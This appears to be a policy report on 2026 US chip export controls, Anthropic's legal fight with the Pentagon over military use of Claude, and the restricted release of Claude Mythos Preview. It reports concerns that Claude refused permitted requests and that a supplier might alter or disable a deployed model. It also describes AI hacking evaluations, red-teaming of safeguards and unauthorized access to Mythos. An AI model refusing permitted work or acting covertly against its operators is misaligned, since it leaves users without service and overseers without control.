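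On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 or its other licensed data-centre chips to China. It didn't explain why. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker graphics card, the RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia can sell under US rules. The orders are worth over $35 billion, but Nvidia may be able to deliver only 5% to 10% of them, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

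### Nvidia's revenue and lobbying

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued China's market for data-centre chips at $50 billion in 2025. *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence thought the H200 might earn Nvidia $10 billion a year there. Sales of licensed data-centre chips were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

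In early December 2025, Huang met Trump and Republican senators on the same day and argued that export restrictions had not slowed China's progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He also said that China would not accept degraded chips, although Nvidia had been selling them there for three years.

That week Congress was preparing to drop the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips before Nvidia could send them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Trump announced the H200 decision a few days later.

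Nvidia probably did more than any other company to loosen the controls, but its lobbying wasn't the only cause. The H200 decision also followed trade talks with China, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, believed that selling older American chips would take customers from Huawei. Nvidia didn't get everything it asked for, since Trump refused to allow sales of its newer Blackwell chips. But the White House sided with Nvidia against the Gain AI Act, and the administration's case for selling the H200 was close to Huang's.

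### The rules and bills of late 2026

US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips, helped China evade US export limits. Nvidia has said it found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to restricted chips. Chinese developers had been renting these chips in other countries, which was legal because the chips never entered China. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to chips with a combined processing score above 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American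 companies that meet reporting requirements.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said it would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the controls cost Nvidia little while chips are scarce, and its main interest in China is keeping a market for later.

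Congressional leaders have also agreed to attach three bills to this year's defence bill, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and limit remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad |
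| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and impose US controls on foreign suppliers |

Neither house had yet passed the final defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The administration had helped draft parts of the measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

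An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's tracking software. The move looks like a response to the threat of regulation, and it weakens the group's claim that tracking may be infeasible.

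### Do sales hold back Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia argues that export controls push Chinese customers to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which then have more money to improve their products. Chinese developers who build on American chips also come to depend on American software. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the controls have cut the company's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to almost nothing.

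A former congressman makes a similar case in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and the American industry lost business. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

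Despite that growth, Huawei's output is still small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, they would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. At its first-half rate, Huawei will ship about 1.1 million. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, limits its production, and separate US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment keep it from making better chips. Chinese AI developers can't yet get enough good chips at home, unlike satellite buyers in 1998, who had good alternatives outside the United States.

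The main disagreement is therefore about whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's total. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that it adds to the total, because Huawei can already sell everything it makes. It also predicts that Beijing will keep subsidising Chinese chips whatever Washington does. Beijing's refusal of the H20 and most of the H200s supports this. Even Sacks conceded within days of the H200 decision that China was rejecting the chips to protect Huawei.

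Nvidia's argument is stronger over the longer term. Epoch AI, a research group, expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2030. Competition from Nvidia would matter more once Huawei can make more chips than it can easily sell. But Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030. For at least the next few years, the evidence favours supporters of controls.

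### How much computing power is at stake

The Institute for Progress, which favours controls, estimated how much more AI computing power the United States would gain than China from chips made in 2026:

| Policy | US advantage |
|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
| Unlimited sales of the B30A, a weaker Blackwell chip | From about 4 times to a slight Chinese lead |

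The ranges are wide because nobody knew how many chips China would buy, or whether developers would use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that only Blackwell chips support. The institute also assumed that China would not restrict imports of the H200, but China did. The actual result for 2026 is therefore probably much closer to the first row than the second, more because of China's restrictions than US ones.

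The 880,000 approved chips would have added about 30% to the computing power available to China if each matched an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April that China had access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Smuggling makes all these figures less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of its computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end is fairly well supported, but the rest depends on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone, with a median estimate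 of 140,000.

Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

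The prices Chinese buyers pay suggest that a shortage of computing power seriously constrains them. By late October a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 on China's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing's own import limits contributed to the shortage, so the price doesn't reflect US controls alone.

### Anthropic and Nvidia on opposite sides

Anthropic wants tighter controls. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits the existing controls with much of America's lead in AI. Infocom reports that on 30 November he asked Congress to put all three chip bills in the defence bill, arguing that a secure lead would let American companies develop their models more carefully.

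The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some theoretical support. In it, a close rival makes the leader less careful, so a wider gap should help. But enmity also makes the leader less careful, and export controls may increase enmity. China threatened countermeasures after the November rule.

A larger problem is that export controls don't slow the race among American developers. A lead over China gives these developers time, but they don't have to use that time for safety. The lead may matter more for regulation, because Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

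Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia gains from having more customers, while Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors are short of chips and if fewer buyers compete for the chips it needs. Both signed the White House accord in September, but it doesn't cover exports. In 2025 Congress dropped the restrictions Nvidia opposed, and a year later congressional leaders have agreed to the three bills Anthropic supports.

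## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a supply chain risk. One court has since blocked most of these measures, but another has let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Other AI companies were willing to supply the military, so Anthropic's refusal probably changed which companies supply it more than what it can do.

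### Google and Project Maven

Google faced a similar choice in 2018. Its software was helping Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against the work, and that June Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, reportedly took over, and its Maven system later became an important military tool for choosing targets. The government didn't punish Google for leaving, but the withdrawal doesn't seem to have delayed the programme for long. Google has since dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

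### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

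Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. Those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, as Judge Rita Lin noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development.

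In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that surveillance law predates AI. An agency that bought location records on millions of people once had too few analysts to study them all, but AI could build a profile of each person. This objection would grow stronger as models improved, even if they became reliable enough to run weapons.

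Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides mainly disagreed about whether a supplier could write limits on these uses into a contract.

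### The ultimatum and the two designations

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Claude; Hegseth tells military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic |
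| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute. But he said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, and said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats seem contradictory, because they treat the same product as both too dangerous to use and essential.

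Trump announced his order more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase out its products. Hegseth's announcement went further and barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, made the formal case for the designations in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, complained about the company's statements to the press, and said it had sought a role in approving operations. As evidence for the last claim, he later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception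 to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational control beyond its usage restrictions.

Michael also gave the example of an Anthropic executive asking a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to an agreement.

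### Lin's ruling against the government

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because one of the laws Hegseth used, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, provides for challenges in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the other designation and to the orders of 27 February. She suspended those measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August.

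The Constitution's First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing people or companies for their opinions. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without that speech.

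Lin decided that it could not prove this. Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years, and in that time the department had given it a top-secret clearance and only praised its work. Nobody in government had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo then cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed working with it on Mythos, Anthropic's new cybersecurity model. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

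The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Its staff testified that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. This is one party's account, but the government offered no evidence against it despite having strong reason to do so. The government's lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same.

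She also found that the designation did not fit the law behind it, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Hegseth had skipped required steps too, such as explaining to Congress why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that no law authorised his ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

Lin did not order the department to buy Claude. When she suspended the measures in March, she wrote that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

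### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

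Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he thought whether the law applied depended on what a supplier does to a product, regardless of its reasons.

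The majority cited two pieces of evidence that Claude might fail the military. Claude had refused requests from researchers at a government agency, and the department was left unsure whether Anthropic's terms allowed the operation discussed above. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected.

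The refusals are weaker evidence than they look. According to Lin, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But the broader worry is reasonable, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and nobody can predict exactly how a model will respond in a situation its testers did not try.

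Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor could have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even make a software company a supply chain risk if it can cut off customers for not paying, because it can deny the government access.

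### How both rulings can stand

The two courts were applying different laws to different decisions:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest wording | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

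The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252 or her conclusion that Anthropic had no hostile motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. Katsas reasoned that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, and found that it excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Each explanation may fit part of what happened. A contract dispute is enough to explain why the department removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it for its accounts.

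The resulting restrictions are narrower than those Trump and Hegseth announced. Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order and protects contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, but the Defense Department can still exclude Claude from defence work. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the department had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. Contractors may struggle to tell which uses count as defence work, and National Law Review expects some to drop Anthropic altogether.

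Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The administration opposed it on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

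### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth's January order left suppliers little room to negotiate. xAI agreed in February to let the military use its models on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the government broke with Anthropic.

OpenAI said it had much the same limits as Anthropic, with no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract wording it published allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes. It bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have security-cleared staff involved.

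Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April. Its contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

The difference matters because American policy allows autonomous weapons as long as commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon that chose its own targets within an area and time set by a commander might meet that standard. Anthropic's terms would prohibit using Claude to run such a weapon if no human were involved in choosing or attacking the targets, whereas OpenAI's might allow it. OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the law and policy in force when it was signed, so later changes should not weaken its limits, but this doesn't make them as strict as Anthropic's.

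In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor that had just won business Anthropic was losing, but the deal's published wording supports his narrower point that OpenAI had accepted a condition Anthropic refused.

### Did the refusal change what the military could do?

Trump's order made little difference at first. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day, 28 February, and the US military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations, according to CNBC reporting reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Claude was reportedly running within Palantir's Maven system, part of the programme that Google had left, and the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

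One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The public doesn't know whether Claude helped choose targets, summarised intelligence or did something more routine. It is also unclear whether either of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike, since neither applies to a target that a human approves.

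Michael told CNBC that by November the military no longer used Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, but this conflicts with RedState's account of what the company had permitted.

The military had at least three other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal could deny it only whatever advantage Claude had over their models. The refusal may have had more effect on the terms those rivals sought. OpenAI had a strong reason to publish its limits and then tighten them while the public was comparing it with Anthropic. If the refusal did influence OpenAI's terms, it produced a weak version of the race to the top, in which a rival copied some of the limits and also took the contract. No public evidence shows that the military has used any company's model for either of the two purposes Anthropic ruled out, but much of this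 work is secret.

### Who should decide

The strongest argument for the Pentagon is democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Amodei himself wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. There is also a practical argument that if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to remember which software would do what, and people could die if software refused a request in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when missions depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

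On the other side, the company that trained a model is often the first to know where it fails. A manufacturer that thinks its brakes are unsafe at high speed should be free not to sell them for racing cars, even if racing is legal. "Lawful" is also a weak limit when the law is older than the technology and government lawyers often decide in secret what that law permits. Refusing to sell is not a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers.

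These principles conflict less than the two sides suggested. The department could insist on its terms, Anthropic could decline them, and the department could then buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department used a rare designation instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. The department's lawyers said that ordinary powers might not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. This is a fair concern, but Lin found that Michael had not mentioned it in his memo and that existing rules already appeared to cover subcontractors.

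Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the measures. A company can afford to refuse an unsafe use much more often if it expects to lose only a contract than if it expects to lose a large part of its business.

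Other companies noticed the risk. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had opposed state AI laws, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of nearly $2 trillion, but its success doesn't show how much the harshest measures would have hurt it, because Lin had blocked them within a month. A smaller company that depended on government work might have given in before a court could help.

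## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software flaws for general release. Only selected organisations would get it, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. British government tests confirmed that the model was a real advance. But maintainers of open-source software have fixed only a small fraction of the flaws it found, and OpenAI had a model not far behind by mid-May. The announcement also helped bring about an executive order on advanced AI models that President Trump signed in June.

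### What a head start is worth

Attackers can no longer use a software flaw once the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a new AI model can find all of them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start using the flaws while the maker is still writing fixes. If the maker gets the model three months early and fixes 60 flaws before attackers get it, they have 40 left. Early access would have no benefit if the maker found every flaw but fixed none.

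Such a lead can't last long, because Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos to find flaws. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes the company's explanation that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which its rivals were pursuing too. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

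Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to the model. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also temporarily gave up sales to the general public. But it gained a lot of publicity and closer ties with some very large customers, so the decision may not have hurt it much overall.

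### What the British tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

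The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version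 with Opus 4.6.

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which covers Mythos and its other models:

| Open-source flaws, to 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
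| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and fewer than 2% of the possible flaws. People have to check each finding, write a report and design a repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The backlog is also growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis from nearly five months into the project, gives totals of 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixed. By November the models had found another 11,813 possible flaws, while maintainers had fixed another 208.

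Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also found that Claude exaggerated how severe the flaws were. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's records were also inconsistent, with a headline count of 421 fixes but only 202 in its detailed list.

Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. The speed of repairs therefore seems to depend at least as much on who makes them as on how capable the model is. None of these figures measures how many attacks the repairs prevented.

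### Who received access and who did not

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* lists the Pentagon among those with access, although the department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a month before the launch.

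On 2 June Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that they came from more than 15 countries, all friendly to the United States. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people.

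Choosing partners this way protects many people per organisation, because a small business benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. But it doesn't help that business find flaws in software it wrote itself. Anthropic said hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, so its roughly 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of them. Confidentiality agreements, which the partners had asked for, also limited what they could tell outsiders, though Anthropic later loosened them.

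A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos without authorization on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks, but hostile users might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

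### How long the lead lasted

On 13 May the AI Security Institute published results for a newer version of Mythos, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It still did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), but both models were well ahead of the institute's forecasts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by February the institute already thought such abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Defenders with Mythos had about five weeks before tests showed a rival model close behind.

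On 2 June, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. By 12 June it had released a similar model, Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours over several weeks trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked universally. Weeks of testing would mean the safeguards already existed in some form when the company said it had yet to develop them. Outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards improved in those ten days or Anthropic accepted a lower standard. In October, Anthropic also began offering qualified security professionals its most capable models with fewer restrictions, through three levels of access.

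### What the June executive order requires

Anthropic discussed Mythos with American officials before announcing it. Almost a month after the announcement, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in August 2024, under President Biden. All five agreements are voluntary. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

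The White House was also preparing an executive order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a plan whose early draft would have made review mandatory. Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days of access to each model. The signed order cut this to 30 days, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the most significant change.

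Trump signed the order on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives orders to federal agencies and none to AI developers:

| What agencies must do | Deadline | What developers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the cyber defences of federal systems | 2 July for the first steps | – |
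| Set up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs | 2 July | Take part |
| Create a secret test of models' hacking abilities, so that the National Security Agency (NSA) can decide which are "covered frontier models" | 1 August | Ask whether a model is covered |
| Design a framework for early government access | 1 August | Give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and help choose those partners |

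The order explicitly bars using this process to create a licensing requirement. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an official said in August the framework had met its deadline. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the text was still unpublished on 13 October. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents, citing people briefed on White House meetings. Developers would restrict their own employees' access during the 30-day review and log who used the model. The framework excludes open models, which others can download and run themselves, and doesn't clearly define how capable a closed model must be to qualify.

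Leaving out open models is a serious gap because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic can cut off a customer who misuses Fable.

### Did the release cause the order?

Most accounts say Mythos played a large part in prompting the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says it triggered the order, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration considers mandatory pre-release vetting of AI models* calls it the catalyst for a policy reversal. Until then, the administration had promised not to interfere with the industry. The order came eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

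But some of this work had already begun. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was drafting an AI security framework by early April, according to Briefly's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework*. CAISI had been testing for nearly two years. OpenAI also announced a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, before the order, and that would have raised much the same concern.

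The government would therefore probably have acted on AI and cybersecurity in 2026 without Anthropic's announcement, but later, and perhaps only after a serious attack. The announcement explains the order's timing and its focus on hacking, but the order was voluntary more because of lobbying and the administration's dislike of regulation.

The effect of the model is also hard to separate from the effect of restricting it. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, officials might have been even more alarmed once they saw what it could do.

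### How voluntary the process turned out to be

In his June essay, Amodei called the order an incremental step and asked for binding law. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.

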